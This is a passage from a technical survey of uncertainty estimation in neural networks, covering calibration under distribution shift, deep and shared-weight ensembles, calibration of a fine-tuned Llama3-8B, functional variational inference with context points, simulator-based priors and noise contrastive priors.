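On the advertising data, temperature scaling performed worse than the plain network. It raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. The most likely explanation is that the plain network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made predictions more confident when the shift had already made them overconfident. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's.

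Of all the methods tested on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the highest entropy on unrelated images of house numbers. High entropy is desirable there, but a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction, so this result does not show that the network can tell house numbers apart from its own classes. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method's predictions were correct less than 65% of the time when their confidence was at least 90%.

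### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Corrupted photographs are convenient because the tester controls the severity of the corruption, but in real hospital and laboratory data the population, the equipment and the annotators may all change together. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of shift with rodent sleep scoring, in which a network labels each four-second window of brain and muscle recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

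They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and held out 36 more for the in-distribution test. The OOD data came from five other groups of animals and consisted of 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and 22 recordings, eight of them of rats, from three outside laboratories. They applied nine approximate Bayesian methods to two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. Several of the methods build on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights a network passes through late in training. SWAG fits a Gaussian to those weights and samples from it. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG apply SWA and SWAG to ten separately trained networks and average the predictions.

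These are the NLL values for some of the methods, with the OOD figures averaged over the five groups:

| Method | U-Sleep, in-distribution | U-Sleep, OOD | CNN-GRU, in-distribution | CNN-GRU, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.396 |
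| MultiSWA | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.133 | 0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |

For U-Sleep, SWA and the deep ensemble are nearly tied on ordinary mice, but the ensemble does far better on the other animals. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWA is ahead of the ensemble in-distribution but behind it under shift. For both designs, mean-field inference is worse than a single network on ordinary mice and better on the other animals, although the uncertainty ranges of the OOD averages overlap. Temperature scaling has little to correct in-distribution, which fits Gillis and Trappenberg's remark that modern networks often need less correction than the older ones that made the method popular. Under shift, it achieves only a small part of the ensemble's gain.

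Combining separately trained networks therefore still helps when the corruptions are natural rather than artificial. Sørensen and colleagues cite a similar result from Seligmann and colleagues (2023), who tested realistic shifts and found that such combinations often improve accuracy and calibration, by an amount that depends on the task and the architecture. They also note that a more accurate approximation to the posterior does not necessarily make a model more robust. The outside cohorts have only four to eight recordings each, so rankings within a single cohort are likely to be noisy. Several things also change at once in each cohort, so the study cannot isolate the change that made results worse.

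AUROC and NLL can also rank models differently. Sørensen and colleagues used the entropy of the predictions to detect OOD recordings. Two older sleep-scoring programs, Spindle and Somnotate, did this best, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 against 0.81 for the deep ensembles. Yet they had by far the worst NLL on those recordings, 0.676 and 0.863. A model can achieve a high AUROC by being more uncertain about unfamiliar recordings than about familiar ones, even if it is much too confident about both.

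Results also depend on the kind of unusual data tested. With a single U-Sleep network, entropy separated unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.72. For windows that human scorers had marked as containing artefacts, the AUROC was 0.44, worse than chance.

### A cheaper ensemble that looks the same in-distribution

Deep ensembles do well in these tests but require a full training run for each member. BatchEnsemble tries to avoid this by sharing one weight matrix $W$ in each layer and giving member $k$ only two short vectors of its own:

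$$W_k=W\odot(r_k s_k^\top),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Whether the members still disagree enough on unfamiliar inputs is hard to tell from in-distribution data.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles, dropout and a single network on tabular data. To create a shift, they chose two important features and moved the rows with the lowest or highest 2.5% of values from the training data to the test set. This resembles a gap split, except that the missing region lies at the edge of the data.

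On the California housing data set, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had an average epistemic variance of 0.001 before the shift. After it, the average was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble, a fivefold difference that was not visible in the in-distribution data. On a diabetes data set, the same kind of shift left the epistemic variance of both methods at or below 0.001, so removing extreme rows does not always produce a test that can distinguish them.

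After the shift in the housing data, the deep ensemble overestimated its error more than BatchEnsemble did. Both had a typical prediction error of about 0.18, or 0.03 when squared, but the deep ensemble's total predictive variance was 0.417, about thirteen times too large on average, and BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, about three times too large. The single network's variance was too small, at 0.044 against a squared error of about 0.29. A few extreme rows may dominate these averages, and the deep ensemble still had the best NLL, narrowly ahead of BatchEnsemble. Blørstad and colleagues concluded that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles while using fewer computing resources.

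Image results differ from the tabular result. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found that the members of a BatchEnsemble compute nearly identical functions and detect OOD images poorly. The tabular result is therefore no reason to expect a shared-weight ensemble to behave like a deep ensemble on photographs.

### Language models and the question of what is out of distribution

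In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-8B, a small open-weight language model from 2024, on data that differed from its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned it on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, then tested its calibration on three other sets. ARC-Challenge has harder questions of the same kind, SciQ has science questions from another source, and CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday situations. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the letter of its chosen answer.

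Plain fine-tuning produced an ECE of 6.5% on ARC-Easy itself, 18.3% on ARC-Challenge, 6.7% on SciQ and 25.4% on CommonsenseQA. It would be easy to conclude that the shift to ARC-Challenge almost tripled the calibration error. But Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge and on SciQ directly, and those runs make a useful control. The table gives ECE in percent:

| Fine-tuning method | ARC-Challenge, tuned on itself | ARC-Challenge, tuned on ARC-Easy | SciQ, tuned on itself | SciQ, tuned on ARC-Easy |
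|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.2 | 18.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Label smoothing | 15.2 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| IB-EDL | 4.0 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

With plain fine-tuning, the model is almost as badly calibrated on ARC-Challenge when it has trained on questions of exactly that kind. Most of the apparent effect of the shift is simply that the questions are hard. (The comparison is not perfect, because ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions and ARC-Easy has 2,251, and a smaller training set may itself lead to overconfidence.)

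The methods that aim at better calibration lose much more. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully certain of the right answer. IB-EDL has the model output an amount of evidence for each answer. EUA-Cal, Xie and colleagues' own method, penalises the model for departing from predictions it made at an early stage. On ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal's error is 3.6% after fine-tuning on the same kind of question and 9.3% after fine-tuning on the easier kind. Part of the improvement is therefore specific to the fine-tuning data, just as a temperature fitted on validation data is partly specific to that data. EUA-Cal and IB-EDL still remain well ahead of plain fine-tuning, and on SciQ they lose hardly anything.

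It is less clear whether any of these questions are out of distribution for Llama3-8B. For an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the reference distribution is the one that produced the training images. For a fine-tuned language model, it could be the distribution of either the fine-tuning data or the pretraining text. CommonsenseQA is unlike the fine-tuning data but may resemble some of the pretraining text. All four question sets date from 2017 to 2019, years before the model, so the pretraining text may even contain some of the questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer will be confident and right, which lowers the calibration error and makes the shift look milder than it would with questions the model had not seen.

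Keeping the test set fixed and changing only the fine-tuning data avoids part of this problem. The pretraining text was the same for both ARC-Challenge columns, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between 3.6% and 9.3%. A test with questions written after the pretraining text was collected would exclude verbatim copies, but not familiar topics. Neither design shows how the model behaves on subjects missing from its pretraining, which would require knowing which subjects are missing.

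The same difficulty affects any Bayesian treatment of fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. A posterior over those matrices would condition on a few thousand questions and treat everything from pretraining as certain. Its epistemic uncertainty would measure only what the questions left undetermined about the added matrices. Gillis and Trappenberg make a similar objection to methods that are Bayesian only in the last layer, because these ignore uncertainty about the features that the layer receives. In the 2019 comparison, last-layer dropout was less uncertain on shifted and OOD data than dropout throughout the network.

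### How far in-distribution performance predicts the rest

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, came close to saying that methods rank the same under shift as they do in distribution, which would make most of this testing unnecessary. They plotted the scores of hundreds of image classifiers, both single networks and ensembles, on ordinary test images against their scores on shifted ones. For CIFAR-10 the shifted images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. For ImageNet they came from ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original procedure.

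This is the share of variation in the shifted score ($R^2$) that a straight line through the in-distribution scores explains:

| Score | CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.853 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| Brier score | 0.876 | 0.989 |
| Root squared calibration error | 0.791 | 0.111 |

The last score is a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the root. Ensembles lay on the same line as single networks. They did better on shifted images than their member networks, but no better than a single network with the same in-distribution score. In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier score as one wider network, both on ordinary images (0.084) and on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set (0.210). The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely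 the same images.

Ovadia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 networks, saw no improvement under medium or strong shift, and inferred that the ensemble's advantage was not due to size. The two findings are compatible if doubling the width did not make those networks match the ensemble's in-distribution performance. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

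They also questioned the usual explanation for the success of ensembles, that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. For predicted probabilities $p$, they measured uncertainty by $U(p)=1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which splits much as entropy does:

$$U(\text{average prediction})=\text{variance between members}+\text{average }U\text{ of the members}.$$

The variance between ensemble members was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the difference mostly shrank to a few percent or less. In a one-dimensional example with an exact posterior, a clear difference remained after the same matching. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

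On calibration alone, Abe and colleagues' data largely support the warning in Gillis and Trappenberg's survey that in-distribution calibration only weakly predicts calibration elsewhere. The results above seem to contradict that warning mainly because they use NLL and the Brier score, which reward accuracy as well as calibration, and accuracy on one data set very reliably predicts accuracy on another. Abe and colleagues found no clear relation between in-distribution and shifted ECE. In-distribution root squared calibration error predicted the shifted value fairly well for CIFAR-10 but hardly at all for ImageNet, where the models fell into two groups with different trends.

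Even with a value of 0.989 for NLL, models typically deviate from the line by about a tenth of the spread across the full set, which ranges from early networks such as AlexNet to much better ones. Someone choosing between dropout, temperature scaling and an ensemble for one architecture is comparing models that lie close together on this scale, so a deviation of that size can change their order. Abe and colleagues also found that strong corruptions could make single networks deviate from the trend.

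The newer studies suggest that the survey's warning is too strong in some settings. Xie and colleagues report ECE for twelve ways of fine-tuning Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy. The methods' ranking by ECE on ARC-Easy has a rank correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on ARC-Challenge, 0.92 with that on SciQ and 0.89 with that on CommonsenseQA. The order of the methods is therefore largely predictable from ARC-Easy, but the size of their errors is not. For example, EUA-Cal has the lowest ECE on both ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, at 1.7% and 12.5%. In the sleep study, the average NLL ranks of the single network, its temperature-scaled version and the nine Bayesian methods have a correlation of 0.82 between familiar and unfamiliar recordings.

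In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image data set, four existing calibration methods reduced the in-distribution ECE from 5.5% to between 1.4% and 2.1% but made OOD detection worse. When the task was to distinguish Tiny-ImageNet images from CIFAR-10 images, the four methods had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.85 for plain training. All four also did worse than plain training when CIFAR-100 was the OOD set. A developer who chose among these methods by in-distribution calibration would therefore have got a poorer detector of unfamiliar images.

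## Functional variational networks and the theory of context points

In the regression tables, mean-field variational inference lost its uncertainty in the gaps between training data. Its training objective compares the weights with a prior over weights, so it doesn't include the network's predictions away from the training data. Since 2019, several methods have put the prior on the function instead. Their training penalty compares the network with this prior at a set of inputs called context points, which someone has to choose.

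### From a prior on weights to a prior on functions

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as Gaussians with independent weights. Training adjusts the means and variances of that distribution, $q(w)$, to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second charges for departing from the prior. For any $q$,

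$$\log p(\mathcal{D})=\mathcal{L}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left-hand side is the log marginal likelihood, the log probability that the model assigns to the data before conditioning on them, and it does not depend on $q$. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore lowers the divergence from the exact posterior by the same amount. Since a divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

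Modellers mostly choose the prior $p(w)$ for computational convenience. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody can tell what such a prior implies about the function, and that its meaning changes as the network grows. On data from a power plant, going from one hidden layer of 100 units to five layers of 500 raised the test error of Bayes by Backprop, the standard mean-field method, from 4.1 to 17.2, while the error of their own method fell from 4.1 to 3.5.

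Their prior is usually a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between two of these values, and with it the modeller can ask for functions that are smooth, periodic or slow to vary. Exact inference with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points. A network can train on small batches, so Sun and colleagues kept the network as the approximate posterior and used the process only as the prior:

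$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big).$$

### Two theorems about finite sets of inputs

The new divergence compares two random functions, each with infinitely many values, and there is no density to put into the usual formula. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 1 reduces it to finite sets of inputs. If $f^X$ stands for the function's values at the inputs in $X$, then

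$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)=\sup_{X\ \text{finite}}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^X)\,\|\,p(f^X)\big).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that none of the finite-set divergences exceeds. The proof uses the fact that any event with a defined probability depends on the function's values at only countably many inputs, which finite sets can approximate. Adding an input to $X$ never lowers the divergence, because observing two random functions at more inputs never makes them harder to tell apart. The divergence on any finite set is at most the true divergence, and usually less.

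Let $\mathcal{L}_X(q)$ be the objective with the divergence computed only on $X$. This divergence can be smaller than the full one, so $\mathcal{L}_X(q)$ can exceed $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. For example, with one observation ($y=0$ at $x_1$), an $N(0,1)$ prior on $f(x_1)$ and noise variance 1, the log marginal likelihood is −1.27. If $X$ leaves out $x_1$, the approximate posterior can fix $f(x_1)$ at 0 without penalty, which gives $\mathcal{L}_X=-0.92$.

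Theorem 2 rules this out when $X$ contains every training input. In that case

$$\mathcal{L}_X(q)=\log p(\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^X)\,\|\,p(f^X\mid\mathcal{D})\big)\le\log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

The identity follows from Bayes' rule because the likelihood depends on the function only through its values at the training inputs. Maximising $\mathcal{L}_X$ brings the network closer to the exact posterior at the points of $X$, but does not directly constrain the network elsewhere.

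### Adversarial and sampled context points

Theorem 1 suggests a game in which one optimiser adjusts the network to raise $\mathcal{L}_X$ while another moves the context points to lower it. Sun and colleagues tried this, but it generalised poorly. The points that maximise the divergence tend to lie close to the training data, where the posterior has moved furthest from the prior.

Splitting the divergence in two shows why that is harmful. Let $f^D$ be the values at the training inputs and $f^M$ the values at $M$ other points. Then

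$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^D,f^M)\,\|\,p(f^D,f^M)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^D)\,\|\,p(f^D)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^M\mid f^D)\,\|\,p(f^M\mid f^D)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is zero when the network continues the function beyond the training inputs exactly as the prior would. The exact posterior does this, so its whole divergence from the prior comes from the training inputs, as Sun and colleagues show in their appendix. In the two-feature example, the posterior of $w_2$ is the same as its prior, so context points with $x_2\neq0$ would add nothing to the divergence of method A. But a network in training does not yet continue the function this way, and only the last term can correct this. That term disappears from the objective if all context points sit at the training inputs. An adversary with unlimited points would also find where the network departs from the prior, but one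 with a few points gains more by placing them near the data.

Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the adversary with random sampling. Each context set mixes training inputs with points from the region where the user wants predictions. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch $\mathcal{D}_s$ of training examples.
2. Draw $M$ random context points from a distribution $c$.
3. Sample the network's weights repeatedly and compute the outputs at both sets of inputs.
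4. Estimate the fit to the data from the outputs at the batch.
5. Estimate the gradient of the divergence from the prior over the combined set. For a Gaussian process, the prior's contribution has an exact formula. The density of the network's outputs has none, so a method called the spectral Stein gradient estimator infers the gradient of its logarithm from the samples.
6. Adjust the distribution of the weights to increase

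$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_s}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y\mid f(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f^{\mathcal{D}_s},f^M)\,\|\,p(f^{\mathcal{D}_s},f^M)\big).$$

In theory, $\lambda$ should be one divided by the number of training examples. Sun and colleagues divided by the batch size instead, to compensate for the penalty being too small and to limit overfitting. On the concrete data, with 927 training rows and 20 of them in each context set, this makes the penalty about 46 times its theoretical weight. The objective is then a valid bound for the batch but not for the data set.

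Their distribution $c$ is uniform over a box twice as wide as the training range in every feature. With one feature, half the random points fall inside the training range. With the eight features of the concrete data, a random point has a $1/2^8$, or 0.4%, chance of being inside the range in all of them. So in all but the smallest problems, these context points are noise inputs outside the range of the data.

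The clearest evidence that context points help comes from problems where the prior encodes a pattern. Sun and colleagues trained on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, all between −2 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 2, and drew 40 random context points from −5 to 5 at each step. With a periodic kernel, the network continued the wave much as the exact Gaussian process did, though with slightly less uncertainty. They consider noise contrastive priors, an earlier method that also places a prior on the outputs at noise inputs, not rich enough to extrapolate this way.

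The usual regression data sets give weaker evidence. The method's test log-likelihood was higher than that of Bayes by Backprop on the energy data (−0.68 against −1.50) but lower on the wine data (−1.04 against −0.98). The splits were random, so the test rows lay among the training rows, far from most of the random context points. On the larger data sets, Sun and colleagues chose between 5 and 50 random points by validation performance, which likewise doesn't test predictions far from the training rows.

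### When any context distribution gives the right answer

Under ideal conditions the choice of $c$ makes no difference. Sun and colleagues proved that the adversarial and sampled objectives both recover the exact posterior if

- the exact posterior is a Gaussian process,
- the approximating family contains every Gaussian process,
- each context set includes all the training inputs and at least two other points, and
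- $c$ covers the whole input space.

By Theorem 2, the best possible $q$ has zero divergence from the posterior on every context set. It therefore matches the posterior's mean at each input and its covariance between each pair of inputs, which together determine a Gaussian process completely. Two extra points are necessary because a divergence computed with only one would never involve the covariance between two new inputs.

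No real network meets the second condition, and training in batches violates the third. When a network cannot match the posterior everywhere, $c$ affects where its errors occur, and the theorem does not show how to choose $c$.

In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of sampling in linear regression on fixed features, where the divergence between functions equals the divergence between weights and can be computed exactly. They compared the exact divergence with three approximations: one set of points held fixed throughout training, a new random set at every step, and new random sets combined with the spectral Stein estimator.

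All three overfitted, as expected when the penalty is too small. Fresh random points came closest to the true posterior. With a fixed set, the mean behaved like a mixture of a penalised fit and an unpenalised one. Adding the spectral Stein estimator generally made the results worse, and on the Boston housing and concrete data the divergence from the true posterior was much larger than with fresh points alone. However, Burt and colleagues left out the heavier $\lambda$, which is meant to counteract overfitting.

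### The divergence is infinite for most Gaussian process priors

A more basic objection, which Sun and colleagues had anticipated in a remark, is that the divergence they set out to approximate can be infinite. Burt and colleagues proved that this is normally the case. The divergence is infinite in both directions if the approximate posterior is a network with finitely many weights and the prior is a Gaussian process that no finite set of features can reproduce, given a mild further condition that holds for the common activation functions. The same happens between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, concluded that the objective is often useless or at least problematic.

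The two-feature example is enough to show the mechanism. Method B fixes $w_2$ at 0 and gives $w_1$ a variance of 1/11. (Take its mean to be 0.) At the single input $(1,1)$, its output has a variance of 1/11 while the prior's has a variance of 2, and the divergence is 1.07 nats. Now add the input $(1,0)$. Method B always gives the same output at both inputs. Under the prior, two equal outputs have probability zero, so one look at the pair settles which distribution produced it. In the formula for two Gaussians with covariance matrices $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$, the culprit is the term

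$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_p}{\det\Sigma_q}.$$

Here $\det\Sigma_p=1$, but $\Sigma_q$ is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero, and the term is infinite.

A real network has the same defect on a larger scale. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, explain it using a linear approximation of the network in its weights. With $p$ weights, the covariance matrix of the outputs has rank at most $p$, so it is singular for any set of more than $p$ inputs, whereas the prior's covariance matrix has full rank for any number of inputs.

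Cinquin and Bamler think this makes approximating the divergence futile and explains why Sun and colleagues had to add a little noise to the function values to stabilize training. Sun and colleagues had attributed the instability to the prior's kernel matrix. They defended finite context sets by analogy with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A perfect second network would always tell them apart, but a limited one still gives a useful training signal.

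A network can approximate the process well even when the divergence between them is infinite, and Burt and colleagues note that models with finitely many features can do this for Gaussian processes. But an average over finite sets cannot estimate an infinite divergence, so Sun and colleagues' objective needs a justification that does not rely on the ELBO. The number of context points also affects more than precision, because without added noise, more points can make the penalty grow without limit.

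The simplest way to keep the divergence finite is to choose a prior that the network can match. If the prior over functions comes from a prior over the weights of the same network, the divergence between functions is at most the divergence between weights, which is finite. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a prior but still has to approximate the supremum. The drawback of this choice is a return to priors that nobody can interpret. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) gives the general rule that the divergence stays finite only if the approximating family is compatible with the reference distribution.

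### Divergences that depend on the context distribution

The other solution is to replace the divergence. Wild and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and stays finite when a covariance matrix is singular. They defined it for functions on the data distribution $\rho$, so functions that differ only where $\rho$ has no probability count as the same.

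Cinquin and Bamler kept closer to the original. They linearised the network, which makes its outputs jointly Gaussian and removes the need for the spectral Stein estimator. Then they drew $M$ context points $x$ from a distribution $\rho$ and computed

$$\hat D^{\gamma}=\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal{N}\big(m_q,\;\Sigma_q+\gamma M I\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{N}\big(m_p,\;\Sigma_p+\gamma M I\big)\Big),$$

where $m_q$, $m_p$, $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the means and covariance matrices at those points, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The added variance prevents either matrix from being singular. As $M$ grows, the estimate converges to a finite quantity, the regularised KL divergence.

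In the original divergence, the context distribution $\rho$ served only to approximate a supremum that did not depend on $\rho$. The regularised divergence is defined in terms of $\rho$, so a different $\rho$ gives a different objective, even with unlimited context points. If $\rho$ never produced an input with $x_2\neq0$, methods A and B would have exactly the same regularised divergence from the prior. Cinquin and Bamler therefore require $\rho$ to give some probability to every open region of the input space. They also give up the guarantee that the objective is a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$.

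The size of the penalty now depends on $\gamma$. For method B at the two inputs above, adding a variance of 0.01 to both diagonals gives a divergence of 2.2 nats, and adding 0.0001 gives 4.5. Each further hundredfold reduction adds another 2.3 nats. The gradient with respect to the variance of $w_1$ hardly changes, though, because the part of the divergence that grows barely depends on that variance. This may also be why Sun and colleagues' training worked even though the target was infinite.

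Cinquin and Bamler cite a proven bound on the estimate's error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. But the bound's constants grow like $1/\gamma^3$, and they set $\gamma$ to $10^{-10}$, so the bound is uninformative at any realistic $M$. They acknowledge that the bound may greatly overstate the error and rely on experiments, in which the estimate converged quickly except for very rough priors with very small $\gamma$.

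On small tabular regression data sets, they could compare both their method and Sun and colleagues' with the exact posterior. Both methods used 500 context points, a mixture of uniform samples and training inputs. With the regularised divergence, the average Wasserstein distance from the exact posterior was 0.050 on the concrete data and 0.057 on the wine data, compared with 0.065 and 0.122 for Sun and colleagues' method. They measured these distances at the test inputs, so the results show a better approximation within the training distribution.

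For unfamiliar inputs they used rows from a data set about songs, cut to the same number of features, and classified rows as familiar or unfamiliar by a threshold on epistemic variance. These are the accuracies on the five tables small enough for an exact Gaussian process, where 0.5 is chance:

| Data | Regularised divergence | Prior from weights | Sun and colleagues' method | Exact Gaussian process |
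|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.893 | 0.705 | 0.594 | 0.952 |
| Concrete | 0.656 | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.933 |
| Energy | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Wine | 0.665 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.787 |
| Yacht | 0.616 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.787 |

Some of the lead over Sun and colleagues' method may come from the choice of context points rather than the new divergence. The first two methods used 500 points from a uniform distribution, while Sun and colleagues' method used 50 such points and 450 training inputs, so it received only a tenth as much correction away from the data. The comparison with the prior from weights is fairer because both methods used uniform points, and there the Gaussian process prior helped on three of the five tables. The exact Gaussian process did better than all three networks on every table but energy.

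### How many context points a prior needs

Very smooth functions need fewer context points than jagged ones, because their values at a few inputs nearly determine their values everywhere else. Cinquin and Bamler tested this on one-dimensional data with two kernels. For the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which produces very smooth functions, 10 context points were enough. For the Matérn-1/2 kernel, whose functions are continuous but jagged, 10 points were too few to reproduce the roughness, but 100 were enough.

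The same difference appears in the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which show how many independent patterns of variation the prior contains. The eigenvalues fall off almost exponentially for the RBF kernel but much more slowly for Matérn-1/2, and more slowly for both in 100 dimensions than in a few. So rougher priors and more features both require more context points. The computing time for the divergence grows with the cube of $M$, so 100 points take about a thousand times as long as 10. Cinquin and Bamler advise using as many points as computing resources allow. On images they used only 20 or 25 per step, and the distribution they drew the points from strongly affected the detection of unfamiliar images.

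Some methods need different numbers of points at different stages. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoided divergences between random functions altogether. They first train a single network, with a penalty on functions that fit the Gaussian process prior badly, and add uncertainty afterwards with a Laplace approximation. For a prior with mean $\mu$ and kernel matrix $K$ at the context points $C$, the penalty is

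$$\tfrac12\,\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big)^\top K^{-1}\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big).$$

The penalty is half the squared RKHS norm of the smallest-norm function that matches the network's deviations from $\mu$ at the context points. The network's actual deviation can be more complicated between those points, so the penalty never exceeds the correct value and is usually below it. Training with a fixed set of points could leave the function poorly constrained between them, so Cinquin and colleagues draw a new set at every step and find that a small set is then enough.

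The Laplace stage needs many more context points because it has to capture the prior's covariance in a single calculation. Cinquin and colleagues take them from a low-discrepancy sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. Numerical errors would otherwise make the posterior variance extremely large, so they also discard directions in weight space until the posterior variance at every context point is no larger than the prior variance.

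In their toy problems, even very few context points gave useful uncertainty estimates and a return to the prior mean away from the data. With a periodic kernel, however, the functions were periodic only within the region that the context points covered. Cinquin and colleagues recommend covering every input at which someone might plausibly use the model. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing where the model will be used.

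### A simulator as the prior

In robotics that region is often known, and so is some of the physics. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, built a prior over functions from a crude simulator. They drew its unknown parameters, such as masses and lengths, at random from plausible ranges, and added a Gaussian process to model whatever the simulator leaves out. At each training step they combined the training inputs with new context points from the input domain, ran the simulator at all of them, and used the results to estimate the prior over the function's values at those inputs. A simulator can be run at any input, so the context points required no extra measurements on the real machine.

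Their method, SimPEL, trains a group of networks jointly, using functional Stein variational gradient descent instead of Sun and colleagues' variational objective. This pulls each network toward the posterior and pushes the networks apart where their outputs are too similar. The context points have the same role as before, and the framework would also work with other inference methods.

Treven and colleagues tested a simulator-based prior on a radio-controlled car that had to learn to park in reverse while drifting. The simulator was a simple bicycle model without tyre dynamics. With this prior, the car needed about half as many practice episodes as with the same inference method and no simulator. By the tenth episode it parked almost perfectly, while the car without the simulator drove away from the target.

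## Training for high uncertainty on noise inputs

Functional variational networks need a prior over whole functions. A simpler requirement is that a model be uncertain where it has no data. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) turns this requirement into a training penalty that needs neither a Gaussian process nor a second data set. Its context points are training inputs with random noise added.

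### Noise contrastive priors

A noise contrastive prior has two parts. The input prior determines where the penalty applies. To draw from it, the trainer takes a training input $x_i$ and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde x=x_i+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_x^2 I).$$

The output prior is a wide Gaussian that describes what the model should predict at $\tilde x$. Its mean could be zero, but Hafner and colleagues use the label of $x_i$ so that the model's best guess near the data stays sensible.

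In the Bayesian version, the network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance, and only the last-layer weights behind the mean are uncertain. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{q(w)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,w)\big]+\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_y,\sigma_y^2)\,\big\|\,q(\mu(\tilde x))\big)\Big].$$

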